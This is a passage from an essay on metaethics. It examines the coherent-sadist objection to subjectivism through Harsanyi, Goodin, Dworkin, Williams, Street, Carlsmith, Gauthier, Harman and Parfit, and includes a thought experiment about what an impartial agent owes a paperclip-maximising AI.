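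The victim's loss would outweigh the preferences of any number of sadists only if it were infinite. Tomasik (2013), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers a person who says he wouldn't accept one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. Tomasik would treat this preference as very strong but not infinite, because an infinite preference would outweigh everybody else's. An infinite loss would also violate the axiom of continuity, because no gamble with any risk of torture could then be as good as an ordinary day.

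The American philosopher John Rawls imagines a similar choice, made by people behind a "veil of ignorance" who don't know which position they will occupy. But his choosers don't use probabilities, and they compare societies by their worst positions, so they would reject the torture however many sadists there were. Harsanyi calls this rule highly irrational. If everyone started out equally well off, the rule would also forbid a vaccine that gave one person only a sore arm and everyone else ten more years of healthy life.

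### Leaving out the sadists' preferences

Harsanyi denies that 200 sadists may torture someone. He first replaces people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which are informed and carefully considered. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he also disregards spurious preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands or a fashionable taste that someone has only persuaded himself he has.

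A coherent sadist's preference may pass all these tests. Harsanyi therefore adds that a moral calculation must exclude antisocial preferences, "such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even when they are true preferences. As the last column of the table shows, the expected value of the torture then becomes −100/(*n* + 1), which is negative for any number of sadists.

Harsanyi's reason is that utilitarians care about people's preferences out of goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. He says the sadist still belongs to the moral community, except for the hostile part of his personality.

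Excluding malicious preferences, though attractive, doesn't follow from the equal-chance model, in which the chooser imagines having each person's preferences, whatever they are. It also conflicts with Harsanyi's second, axiomatic argument for utilitarianism. He assumes that each person's preferences and an impartial judge's moral preferences are coherent in the decision theorist's sense, and that an outcome is morally better if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. From these axioms he proves that moral value is a positively weighted sum of everyone's utilities. If people also deserve equal treatment, the weights are equal. But suppose a malicious man wants a dead rival's name misspelt on a plaque, and nobody else minds either way. By the last axiom, the misspelling is morally better. To avoid this, Harsanyi has to remove malicious preferences before he applies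 the axioms, so the axioms can't be his reason for removing them.

He also has to decide which preferences are antisocial. His list includes resentment, but if Simon had got his promotion by forging Helen's references, her wish to see him punished might be fair. To distinguish that wish from malice, he needs a view about what Simon deserves.

Goodin, in *Laundering preferences* (1986), hopes to find grounds for exclusion within people's own preferences. A state can protect people from cruel majorities by giving them rights, which block certain decisions whatever the majority wants. Goodin thinks this comes too late, because a state that has weighed the pleasure of humiliating someone has already shown that person disrespect. He would rather it refused to count such preferences in the first place, and he suggests five justifications for what he calls laundering them:

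- The choice that seems to reveal a preference may rest on ignorance or confusion.
- People may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others do the same.
- People may wish they didn't have a preference.
- A preference may conflict with something else that the person is logically committed to wanting.
- The reason for counting preferences at all may be a reason not to count some of them.

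The first three would justify ignoring many cruel preferences, including the ashamed Helen's grudge. But Caligula isn't confused and doesn't wish he were different, and an emperor has little to gain from a pact of mutual tolerance.

In the fourth and more ingenious justification, Goodin argues that a sadist finds it more satisfying to kick a man than a dog only because people recognise that a man has greater dignity, so the sadist is committed to wanting public policy to respect human dignity. Perhaps he is, but a vandal who slashes famous paintings also needs people to value paintings, and it doesn't follow that he wants the one he is slashing kept safe. And a sadist who cares only about agony, not humiliation, doesn't need his victims to have any special dignity.

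The fifth and last justification, for which Goodin cites Harsanyi's point about sympathy, does exclude Caligula. But it assumes that the purpose of counting preferences is to express sympathy. Someone who counted them only to find out what people want would have no reason to leave any out.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin divides preferences differently, as Chang explains. A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, while an external preference is about what other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school might favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thinks utilitarians should count only personal preferences. If external preferences counted, a person's prospects would depend partly on how much other people liked or respected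 them.

Dworkin described counting external preferences as a form of double counting. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out would undercount the people who hold them. Chang agrees with Hart, because counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later argued that utilitarians can't be neutral about a Nazi's preference that Aryans' wishes should count for more than Jews', since utilitarians believe that everyone's wishes count equally. Chang answers that utilitarians could think the Nazi's theory false and still count his preference, though they would then be acting rather like opinion pollsters. The argument also wouldn't apply to Caligula, who wants his victims to suffer but needn't have a theory that they matter less.

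We can apply the distinction between personal and external preferences without first deciding which preferences are nasty, but excluding external preferences also excludes kind ones. If a town votes on whether to build a children's hospital, the wishes of childless people who want it for other people's children would count for nothing. Harsanyi had accepted this consequence by 1988, when he endorsed excluding all external preferences. The distinction also may not exclude every sadistic preference. Martin the baker's wish for a fire he would never hear about is clearly external, but a man who tortures for fun wants an enjoyable experience for himself. Chang notes that Dworkin never specifies which goods personal preferences can be for. If this man's enjoyment doesn't count, it must be because of what he enjoys.

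Sen has an example that shows how hard it is to avoid judging preferences by their content. A poor man gains some utility and a rich man loses some, either because the government taxes the rich man and gives the money to the poor one, or because it lets the poor man torture the rich one. If the utilities are the same in both cases, anyone who looks only at how far people's preferences are satisfied must say that the two outcomes are equally good. Chang accepts that a theory which distinguishes them no longer ranks outcomes by utility alone. Most people would think this an improvement, but such a theory rests on both people's preferences and a moral judgement about which satisfactions count.

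### An agent that only wants paperclips

Malicious preferences are a comparatively easy case, because most people are happy to ignore them. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips is a different problem, because it bears nobody ill will and so Harsanyi's rule against antisocial preferences doesn't apply to it. Suppose Nadia wants to help everyone impartially, and one of these systems exists in a part of the universe that she can affect but will never visit. It isn't obvious what she owes the system.

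Helping someone can mean doing what is good for them or giving them what they want. The two usually, but not always, go together. Nadia might offer to pay for a friend's holiday when he would much rather she gave the money to his daughter's school. If she insists on the holiday for his own good, she is imposing her judgement on him. A moral realist can at least say that her judgement might be correct. But if nothing is good for anyone independently of people's attitudes, she can say only that she would prefer him to have the holiday.

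The paperclip maker has no comforts or friendships for Nadia to promote, so she must either give it paperclips or give it nothing. If it is conscious and longs for paperclips, making a few for it seems kind, even if it never finds out. She may well think wanting paperclips is pointless, but it would think the same of many of her hobbies. If she refuses because she thinks its goal is worthless, she isn't giving its preferences the same weight as other people's.

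But suppose there are trillions of these systems. If Nadia counts every preference according to its strength, she may have to close hospitals to build paperclip factories. Tomasik illustrates this way of counting with a universe with only two agents. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them, twice as strongly. Tomasik suggests that it is then best not to build the towers. This method ignores what the preferences are about. If a vast number of distant agents want a patch of desert covered with paperclips, and one conservationist wants it left alone, the method favors the paperclips. If the distant agents want an animal to be in agony there instead, and the animal's wish to escape is no stronger than the conservationist's, the method favors the agony just as strongly. Almost everyone finds the second result much worse, which suggests that they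 care about something besides the number and strength of the preferences.

Nadia also has to decide which agents to include. A factory run by sophisticated but unconscious software might rank outcomes and pursue the ones it ranks highest. Some people would say that its preferences don't matter because it has no experiences. Tomasik is willing to give even a thermostat an extremely tiny weight, though he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. Nadia can't settle this by consulting everyone's preferences, because she first has to know whose preferences to consult.

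People could also manipulate the count by creating agents who share their preferences. Someone who wanted a desert covered with paperclips could build a billion agents that wanted the same thing. A sadist with 50 supporters who would otherwise lose the count could win it by manufacturing another 150.

Nadia might reasonably settle for a compromise. She could make paperclips when that takes little effort, and bargain fairly with paperclip makers if she had to share a world with them. But she could save most of her efforts for things she thinks worth having, such as friendship, knowledge and freedom from pain, and offer these equally to anyone who wants them. She would then be impartial among those who want what she offers, but not among different preferences, because she chose what to offer.

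### Why take up the impartial standpoint?

If philosophers solved all these problems and agreed on an impartial standpoint from which torture is clearly bad, they could answer the part of the argument from the coherent sadist that concerns moral goodness. Caligula's preferences wouldn't make his victims' agony morally good, because his victims' preferences would count too. For the man at the pond, walking past the child would be morally worse than saving her, whether or not he cared about her.

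But the argument also concerns what Caligula has reason to do. He can agree that an impartial observer would condemn him and still not care what impartial observers think. Harsanyi's model describes what he would choose if he had an equal chance of being anyone, but he knows that he is the emperor. Hare's rules apply to people who make moral judgements, and Caligula can order the torture without claiming that he ought to.

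In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi admits that reason alone doesn't require anyone to obey morality, and he thinks Kant was wrong to believe it does. He thinks we can prove only conditional instructions, such as that if you want to do what an impartially sympathetic observer would approve of, you should act in a certain way. He doesn't regard this as a serious setback, because he thinks people can discuss morality rationally only if they already share some basic moral commitments.

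Anyone who hopes that impartiality will rescue subjectivism faces a problem. If an agent's reasons come from that agent's own preferences, Caligula has no reason to be impartial unless impartiality would serve something he wants. If his victims' preferences directly give him a reason to stop, that reason is categorical, and his own preferences can't explain it. A defender of an ideal observer theory must also explain why the reactions of an observer with Firth's list of traits should have authority over anyone, which parallels Enoch's challenge to idealising subjectivists.

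Defenders of impartial theories can reply that defining morality and motivating people to be moral are separate tasks. A driver doing 50 in a 30 zone is speeding even if he cares nothing for the law, and his indifference doesn't make the definition of speeding wrong. Whether he has a reason to slow down is another question, and the answer may depend on the police, his passengers or his conscience. Similarly, "morally bad" could mean something like "what an impartial and sympathetic observer would disapprove of", and that description would fit Caligula's conduct whatever he wanted. Railton's separate accounts of a person's good and of moral rightness allow the same division.

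This reply correctly explains how people can truly call Caligula's conduct morally bad without first showing that he is irrational. But many people expect more of morality than of a speed limit. When they tell a torturer that he shouldn't do it, they mean more than that he is breaking the rules of a practice he may not care about. If Michael Smith is right that people ordinarily take morality to provide categorical reasons, an impartial theory that supplies none leaves out something essential, and calling motivation a separate task does not fix the omission.

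The philosopher Nick Zangwill argues that if rightness consists in an observer's approval, then anyone who tries to do what is right is just seeking approval, which seems shallow. Kawall (2004), in *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty*, replies that this depends on why the person wants the approval. He describes one woman who hopes saints will think she is cool, and another who wants their approval because she thinks it is what makes an act right. Only the first is shallow. Many religious believers likewise think that what is right is what God approves of, and it would be odd to call them all cynics. A defender of the observer could add that people can help someone because that person is in pain, just as Ana helps her sister, without thinking about approval or explaining why pain counts.

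An impartial theory can fit the motives of decent people quite well. Adam Smith thought that almost everyone wants to deserve praise, and if he was right, almost everyone has some motive to consult an impartial spectator. Hare's archangel would make sure that children grew up with such a motive. Societies also give people selfish motives to respect each other's interests by punishing those who don't.

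None of this applies to Caligula, who grew up without the archangel, doesn't care whether he deserves praise, and commands the people who would punish him. Someone who accepts both an impartial account of moral goodness and a subjectivist account of reasons has to say that torturing his victims is morally bad and that he has conclusive reason to do it. His victims and anyone who cares about them can be certain that the torture is morally bad, which may help them agree on what to do about him but won't help them persuade him.

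## Accepting that the coherent sadist makes no mistake

Anyone who says that Caligula has conclusive reason to torture people rejects premise 4 of the argument from the coherent sadist, that no one has reason to torture people for fun. Some Humeans reject it openly. They admit that a sadist could know all the facts, think clearly and still not be overlooking any reason to stop, and they think critics exaggerate how much we lose by admitting this.

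### The man who doesn't care about his wife

In his 1989 essay *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame*, Williams imagines a man who treats his wife badly. Someone tells the man he has a reason to be nicer to her, namely that she is his wife, and he answers that he doesn't care. His critic tries other appeals, but nothing the man wants, or would come to want by reasoning from his existing motivations, gives him a motive to treat her better.

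Williams holds that all reasons are internal, meaning that the agent could reach them by sound deliberation from motives he already has. He doubts that there are external reasons, which would apply to the husband even if no such deliberation could lead him to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to explain how moral theories can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. A reason unconnected to anything a man cared about would be alien to him in this way.

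The critic can still truly say that the husband is selfish, inconsiderate and brutal, and that it would be better if he were nicer to his wife. The only thing the critic can't truly add is that the husband has a reason to be nicer. Williams thinks people want to add this because it suggests that the husband is irrational. He calls that suggestion "bluff" once they have conceded that no amount of clear thinking would move the husband.

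T. M. Scanlon replied in *What We Owe to Each Other* that the other criticisms already include the disputed one. To call the husband inconsiderate is to say that he fails to respond to things we regard as reasons, and Scanlon asks what else it could mean. Williams could answer that it means he isn't moved by his wife's unhappiness, though decent people would be, and that we think worse of him for it. Similarly, people call a guard dog vicious without supposing that it has overlooked a reason not to bite.

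But people blame the husband and not the dog. Williams's explanation is that most people want the respect of at least some others. If the husband's sister, whom he admires, tells him he has a reason to treat his wife better, her words may give him one, because he doesn't want her to despise him. In blaming him, she treats him as if he already had the reason she is helping to create. This can't work on a man who wants nobody's respect, and Williams thinks people tend to regard such a man as hopeless or dangerous instead of blaming him. That seems roughly true of how people talk about the worst murderers, although the families of their victims usually go on blaming them.

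### Two creatures and a poisonous plant

The husband lacks a reason that most people think he has. On Street's theory, Caligula also has a reason that most people think nobody could have.

*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) retells one of Street's simplest examples. One primitive creature values only its own survival, and another values only its own death. Each comes across a plant without knowing that it is poisonous. The first creature has a reason to leave the plant alone, and the second has a reason to eat it. Either creature can be wrong about what to do because it can be wrong about the plant, but it can't be wrong to value what it values, since it has no other value to judge by.

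People have many values, so any one of them can fail by the standards of the rest. This is how Street explains the error of the woman who wants to eat the chili that would kill her. Street calls her view constructivism because it holds that an agent's reasons are whatever follows from the agent's values and the facts, as a verdict in a game follows from the rules and what the players did. If Caligula's other values support his cruelty, or if he has no others, then on this view he makes no mistake, and neither does the creature that wants to die.

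Street presents this as an analysis of what valuing involves, with no assumptions about what is worth valuing. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy course, argues that she needs at least one such assumption. Suppose Ana thinks her brother must get to Rome today, and he can get there only by plane. By Ana's standards, he has a reason to take a plane. It doesn't follow that he has one, because Ana may be wrong that he must get to Rome. The step from "by Caligula's standards, he has a reason to torture" to "Caligula has a reason to torture" therefore needs a justification. Street's is that an agent's own deepest values have authority over that agent's reasons. The handout points out that this is itself a claim about what people have reason to do, and that nobody can derive it from the concept of valuing.

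The objection doesn't show that Street's assumption, which many people find attractive, is false. But it does separate two claims that are easy to confuse: that Caligula makes no mistake, and that he has a reason to torture. Someone could accept the first and deny the second, perhaps because they think there are no normative reasons at all. That position doesn't challenge premise 4, but it has the same drawback as Smith's 1994 theory without convergence, since it leaves Caligula's victims with no reason to run away. Street's position gives everyone reasons, including a reason for Caligula to torture.

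### Street's replies about Caligula

*Objectivity and Truth* summarises several of Street's replies to people who find this intolerable. One is that real people almost never meet the conditions for being a coherent sadist. Hopster (2017) develops this point in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*. An ideally coherent Caligula knows exactly what torture does to people, foresees that others will condemn and punish him, and can think of many other ways to amuse himself. He considers all of this and still prefers torture. The historical emperor had a reputation for killing on a whim, which doesn't suggest much reflection, so Hopster thinks he was probably mistaken by his own standards.

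However, on Street's theory a person can have a reason without being perfectly coherent. The judgment that she has that reason only needs to withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments. A torturer might have muddled opinions about money and break his diet every evening, while everything he cares about most supports his cruelty. The rarity of perfect coherence therefore doesn't show that such well-supported cruelty is rare. The proud Helen is an ordinary person, and her grudge fits with the rest of her character.

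Greif doubts that Street can always find a mistake even in people whose values conflict. A smoker called Alex cares more about his health and his future projects than about cigarettes. He knows this, says "To hell with it!" and carries on smoking. Street would like to say that Alex is giving his health less weight than his own values require. But he may have changed his values, in which case he is making no mistake, and Greif finds nothing in Street's theory to distinguish these two cases. A man who acts against his own long-standing kindness could also say that his values had changed.

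This objection probably relies too much on one moment. If Alex lies awake worrying about his lungs and tries again to quit in the spring, he still values his health, whatever he said while smoking. But the objection does show that Street's criticism of cruel people depends on their having some kindness left. If it has really gone, she can't say they are betraying it.

Street also thinks that the more fully we imagine Caligula, the less strange it will seem that he has a reason to torture. Hopster quotes her remark that such an agent would look more like "an interesting visitor from another planet" than a human being. Some wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, which the larvae then eat from the inside. Nobody thinks the wasps are making a mistake, and perhaps we would think the same of a sufficiently strange Caligula.

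This may well weaken the impression that he is irrational, but it is less likely to weaken the impression that something terrible is happening in his cellar. That second impression is a large part of what makes premise 4 attractive. Street can accept this, because she doesn't say that the torture is acceptable or that anyone else should tolerate it.

Her most important reply is that Caligula's reasons are only his. A chess player can see that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen and still do everything she can to prevent it. Learning that Caligula is coherent doesn't weaken his victims' reasons to escape or other people's reasons to lock him up. If anything, it strengthens them, since there is little hope of persuading him to stop.

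*Objectivity and Truth* adds that on Street's view we would be within our rights to stop the sadist. This is true if it means only that our values support stopping him, but his values support resisting us in the same way. Critics want to say that we would be right and he would be wrong. Whether a Humean can say so depends partly on what "wrong" means.

### Whose standards fix the word "wrong"

On Street's view, whether someone has a reason depends on that person's own standards, whoever is speaking. Greif explains that Street chose this deliberately, so that two people who argue about Caligula's reasons are arguing about the same thing. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco, 2018) applies a similar theory to one of Street's examples, a woman who values counting blades of grass above everything else. On this theory, "She ought to buy a calculator" is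 true because her aims and beliefs together require it. Someone who says this reports what follows from her attitudes without taking a stand on the purchase. By the same reasoning, "Caligula ought to torture them" could be true without being a recommendation.

Schwartz and Velasco leave the words "right" and "wrong" for another occasion, and a Humean might treat these words differently. A reader commenting on exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) notes that Street herself seems to separate moral reasons from what a person has reason to do overall. Suppose the speaker's standards fix what "wrong" refers to. When Ana calls something wrong, she means that it has the features she condemns given her considered values, such as causing pain for amusement. Torture has those features whoever does it, so Ana speaks truly when she says "Torture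 is wrong, whatever Caligula values".

Ana can go further and say that torture would be wrong even if she approved of it. She can say this even if her values fix the meaning of "wrong", because she uses her actual values to describe a case in which she has different ones. Suppose a village measures land with a rod kept in the church. The villagers can truly say that a certain field would still be forty rods long if someone had sawn the rod in half, because they use the rod's actual length to describe the imagined case. *Subjectivism and moral authority* describes this proposal, on which a person who values joy can truly say that joy would still be good even if they had valued only paperclips.

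This gives Humeans an answer to people who think their theory makes Caligula's conduct right. Greif says it does, since Caligula's actions follow from his own standpoint. But Greif assumes that we can translate all talk of right and wrong into talk about people's reasons. A Humean who thinks the speaker's standards determine what counts as wrong rejects that assumption, and can say that Caligula acts wrongly and has conclusive reason to act as he does.

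But Caligula can use the same theory. If his own standards fix what he means by "wrong", he speaks truly when he says "Sparing prisoners is wrong, whatever Ana values". He and Ana then don't contradict each other, any more than a woman in Glasgow who says "It's raining here" contradicts her sister in Madrid who says it isn't. Yet Ana and Caligula seem to disagree. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made this point with an imaginary planet, Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use words just like "good" and "wrong" to guide their lives, but apply them by different standards. If people from Earth met them and argued about what is wrong, most of us would think that the two groups disagreed, not that they meant different things by the same word.

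A Humean can reply that not all disagreement is about facts. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave the example of two friends choosing a restaurant. One wants music and the other doesn't. They may agree on every fact about the restaurants and still disagree about where to go. Ana and Caligula disagree in this way about what should happen to his prisoners.

Hopster cites evidence that ordinary people recognise disagreements in which neither side is mistaken. Khoo and Knobe found moral conflicts in which people tended to say both that the two speakers disagreed and that neither had to be incorrect. Sarkissian and colleagues found that people tend to think there is one right answer when the disagreement is within their own culture, but become more relativist as the people involved become less familiar, with extraterrestrials as the extreme case. Wright and colleagues found that responses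 also vary by issue. Many people in their study classed both early abortion and robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as moral issues, but they treated the first as having an objective answer in only 15% of cases and the second in 60% to 85%.

Like the work by Pölzler and colleagues, these results make it harder to claim that everybody is a moral realist without knowing it. But as Hopster says, nobody had tested the case of an ideally coherent Caligula, and people who are relaxed about aliens with strange customs may be less relaxed about one who tortures children. In any case, because such studies concern how people talk and think about morality, they can't show whether Caligula is missing something.

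To see how much the theory of meaning settles, suppose we stop using the word "wrong". Call an act A-wrong if it violates Ana's standards and C-wrong if it violates Caligula's. Everyone can agree that torturing the prisoners is A-wrong and that sparing them is C-wrong. A realist will say that there is a further fact about which standard is correct. A Humean will say that only the practical conflict over the prisoners remains. This is the same disagreement they had before anyone mentioned meanings. The theory allows Ana to say a sentence she wanted to say, which is worth having, but any advantage it gives her over Caligula, he also has over her.

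### Telling someone to stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related objection in *Subjectivism and moral authority*. He imagines some bored men who decide it would be fun to rough up a homeless man who sleeps in a nearby alley. They push him down when he tries to run. One kicks him and breaks something in his side, and another beats him with a plastic crate. A passer-by, who can confront them without any risk, looks them in the eye and says "Stop".

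Someone could advise the men that they might regret the beating if they thought about it properly, but telling them to stop is a command. Carlsmith, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Darwall, uses Hobbes's distinction between counsel and command. If a man is standing on your foot, you can inform him that by his own standards the world would be better if he moved, or you can tell him to get off. Most people would tell him to get off, and think they were entitled to. A man who refuses chemotherapy may be making a terrible mistake by his own standards, but this doesn't obviously entitle anyone to order him into hospital. So being entitled to command someone is different from being able to show that he is mistaken.

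"Stop" isn't simply force either. The passer-by may be ready to pull the men away, and they may give in because they are afraid of him. But he takes himself to be doing more than imposing his will on them as they imposed theirs on their victim. He thinks they are bound to stop whether or not he can make them. This is what Carlsmith means by moral authority, and he doubts that subjectivists can account for it, because on their view each person seems to be just trying to bring about what he wants. (He also doubts that objective values would supply it by themselves.)

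Williams's account of blame explains part of what happens in the alley. The passer-by addresses the men as people who can still feel shame, and this may make them able to feel it. One of Carlsmith's readers similarly suggests that "Stop" appeals to values the speaker assumes the men share. People often do pause when somebody says it in the right tone, and the pause may be long enough for them to notice what they are doing.

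This is a good explanation of why the word sometimes works, but having authority isn't the same as being obeyed. If the men laugh and carry on, the passer-by will still think they had to stop. Saying that beating people is wrong in his sense of the word won't help him either, since that only tells them which standards he is using. Carlsmith needs something that could bind people who don't share the passer-by's values.

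### Norms for agents with different aims

He tentatively suggests that the authority comes from norms that agents with very different aims all have reason to uphold. An agent that loves paperclips and a person who loves music will both do better under rules that leave each of them room to pursue what they want than if they spend their resources fighting. When the passer-by tells the men to stop, he speaks on behalf of such rules as well as for himself and the victim. He also shows the men a kind of respect by including them in a community that lives by the rules, instead of treating them as he would treat a tiger or an avalanche.

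The philosopher David Gauthier develops an account of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that even agents who take no interest in one another have reason to become the sort of people who keep agreements. Suppose two traders each decide whether to deal honestly or cheat. The table shows what the first trader gains.

| | The other deals honestly | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Deals honestly** | 2 | 0 |
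| **Cheats** | 3 | 1 |

Each person gets 1 more by cheating, whatever the other does. If both reason this way, each gets 1 when they could have had 2. Gauthier's solution is to look at dispositions instead of single choices. A conditional cooperator deals honestly with people she takes to be conditional cooperators too, and cheats everyone else to protect herself.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half the traders are conditional cooperators and half always cheat. Two conditional cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time and otherwise both cheat, while a cheat manages to fool a conditional cooperator 20% of the time. On average, a conditional cooperator gains

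0.5 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 1.3,

and a cheat gains

0.5 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.2.

So people do better by being honest with honest people. But if cheats could fool conditional cooperators 40% of the time, the conditional cooperators would average 1.2 and the cheats 1.4. The argument therefore depends on people being fairly good at telling whom they can trust. When they are, it shows that agents who care about completely different things can each have a reason to accept restraints, even if neither values the other's aims.

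In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman argues that moral duties come from an implicit agreement that people already have, in which each person intends to act in certain ways as long as others do. He thinks this explains why most people regard the duty not to harm others as much stronger than the duty to help them. Everyone, rich or poor, gains from a rule against harm. A strong rule of mutual aid would mostly benefit the poor and weak and burden the rich and strong, so the two sides settle for a weaker one. Even a weak rule would require the man at the pond to save a child when he would lose nothing by it, provided he is a party to the agreement.

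If he isn't, Harman thinks it is out of place to say that he ought to. He finds it odd to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews, but natural to call him evil. He thinks only the first judgment implies that Hitler had reasons to refrain, which he may not have had. This is very close to what Williams says about the husband. On Harman's view, then, the agreement can give people authority over one another only if they have joined it.

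Michael Smith objects that bargaining accounts leave out powerful agents who don't need anyone's cooperation. A man who can take whatever he wants gains nothing by promising not to. The same problem arises for the weak. The homeless man in the alley has nothing the men want to trade for, and he can't hit back. Gauthier accepts a version of this consequence, since he thinks that animals and some severely disabled people fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Long before, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, and concluded that we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice. On Hume's view, then, the weak depend on other people's kindness, which the men in the alley lack.

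A defender of bargaining can point out that the homeless man may have friends whom the men need as employers and neighbours, which would give the men a reason to accept a rule that protects him. Most protection of the weak probably works something like this. But the men's reason then comes from the power of the people who care about him, and it would disappear if nobody cared or if the men could keep the beating secret. Carlsmith mentions choosing norms without knowing who one will be. This would protect the homeless man, but Caligula has no more reason to respect that choice than he had to respect Harsanyi's.

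Another complaint is that the account gives the wrong explanation of why the beating is wrong. It seems wrong because of what it does to the man, not because it breaks a rule that helps agents with different aims get along. Defenders can partly answer that the rule could make his pain a reason for the men to stop without being the reason itself, just as Ana's caring makes her sister's pain a reason for her. Still, Carlsmith admits that his own suggestion doesn't capture his reaction to the scene, which feels more like God roaring in anger. But he says he would rather live in the real world than pretend that such a thing exists.

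### What a Humean can still say

A Humean can condemn Caligula wholeheartedly. She can call him cruel, call the torture wrong in her sense of the word, and risk her life to free his prisoners. If she wants them safe for their own sake, she has a reason to help them that doesn't depend on Caligula's agreement, a bargain, or a belief that her values hold independently of anyone's preferences. A man who learns that he met his wife only because he missed a train doesn't usually love her less, and it isn't clear why someone who learns that her compassion depends on human nature should care less about people in pain.

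She can also say that some moral judgments are more objective than others. Hopster proposes that a judgment is objective to the extent that it follows from many different standpoints. Given what humans have in common, "Torture for fun is wrong" would follow from nearly every human standpoint. Someone who considers a judgment objective in this sense expects others to be committed to it even if they haven't noticed. For instance, a man who objects to eating bluefin tuna may tell a friend who orders it that her own concern for endangered species gives her a reason not to eat it. If she has that concern, he is right about her reasons and she is wrong.

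This kind of objectivity is useful, but it fails in the cases where critics most want it. However many other people agree that Caligula should stop, it doesn't follow from his own standpoint that he should. Hopster suggests that in such extreme cases we shouldn't regard the eccentric as a moral agent. That would preserve the claim that torture is wrong from every moral agent's standpoint, but only by excluding the one agent who disagrees. It would also class Caligula with tigers and avalanches, which we can fight but not accuse, and many of his victims would want to accuse him.

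The loss is easier to feel when someone changes. Greif describes a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now deeply regrets having joined. Suppose that when he was young he knew the relevant facts, and that nothing he cared about counted strongly against joining. Hopster doubts that the case makes sense. He thinks that if the young man really had no reason to reject his racism, it is peculiar for the older one to criticise him for not finding one. But people do look back in this way, and it doesn't seem confused. If moral words follow the speaker's standards, the older man can truly say that what he did was wrong, and he can be ashamed of it and try to make amends. But he can't truly say that he had a conclusive reason not to join and failed to see it.

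## Whether objective values would do better

A moral realist can supply the claim that the former Klan member is missing, which is that the suffering the Klan caused was a conclusive reason not to join and he failed to see it. Realists also say that the agony of Caligula's victims gives him a reason to stop and gives everyone else a reason to stop him, and that neither reason depends on what anybody wants.

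If the argument from the coherent sadist succeeds, it shows only that preferences alone don't ground reasons, which leaves open whether anything else does. Realists still need a positive case for reasons that are independent of preferences, and such reasons should also give them a better answer to Caligula than subjectivists have.

### Parfit's agony argument

Many subjectivists can live with the thought that a man who cares about nobody has no reason to be moral. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit therefore starts from something they find harder to give up, which is a person's own future pain:

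1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid agony that they would otherwise suffer later.
2. Someone could have no desire now to avoid it, even after ideal deliberation.
3. If subjectivism is true, that person has no reason now to avoid it.
4. So subjectivism is false.

Parfit calls the argument decisive. In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel accepts the first premise and tries to show that a subjectivist can accept it too.

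The argument concerns future agony because present agony causes subjectivists little trouble. Anyone in agony wants it to stop. Parfit holds that the badness lies in having a sensation one dislikes, not in the sensation itself, and that people have no reason to like or dislike the sensations they do. Sobel uses this against Parfit, who has granted that an attitude nobody has any reason to have can give people reasons.

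Parfit answers that dislikes aren't desires, because a person can dislike only a sensation they are having now, while desires can aim at the future, and because nothing counts as fulfilling a dislike. Sobel replies that this shows only that dislikes differ from some desires, since a single glass doesn't fulfil a settled preference for one malt whisky over another either. Ventham (2018), in *Subjective Normativity*, goes further and argues that an experience is unpleasant because the person having it wants it to stop for its own sake.

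The rest of the dispute is about whether an agent's future preferences give him reasons now. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, imagines a fearless young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. He knows that if he falls, he may be in terrible pain and spend the rest of his life cursing his younger self, but he doesn't care. It isn't obvious whether a subjectivist should say he has a reason to use a rope.

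Ventham follows Street in denying premise 1. If the mountaineer has no desire to avoid future pain, even in the back of his mind, he has no reason now to avoid it. She thinks this conclusion is easy to accept, because hardly anyone is like this. Someone who orders a pizza despite meaning to eat better still wants to be healthy, and has only given in to a more vivid desire.

Sobel denies premise 3. Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, describes Parfit's argument as a threat to versions of subjectivism that ground present reasons in present desires. Sobel thinks subjectivists needn't hold such a version. He proposes a Reasons Transfer Principle, on which if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to make getting it easier. The mountaineer will have a reason to be free of pain, so he has a reason now to use the rope.

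Parfit would object that a subjectivist can't impose the transfer principle on someone who doesn't care about his future. But subjectivists already require people to take the means to their ends and to have transitive preferences, whether or not they care about doing so. Sobel thinks the transfer principle is similar, because it doesn't tell the mountaineer what to want. If Parfit still insists that a view with this principle is objectivist, Sobel advises subjectivists to keep the view and stop calling it subjectivist, since all reasons would still come from concerns that people have no reason to have.

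Shemmer finds the defence circular. Sobel says that the principle serves the agent's concerns, but whether future concerns count today is what's in dispute. The fact that a concern will be mine doesn't show that I should act on it now, just as I needn't celebrate today a birthday that is ten years away. Shemmer also imagines someone who will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money. It seems odd that he must start working towards that fortune now, when it doesn't appeal to him. Shemmer thinks that future reasons sometimes, but not always, give people present reasons.

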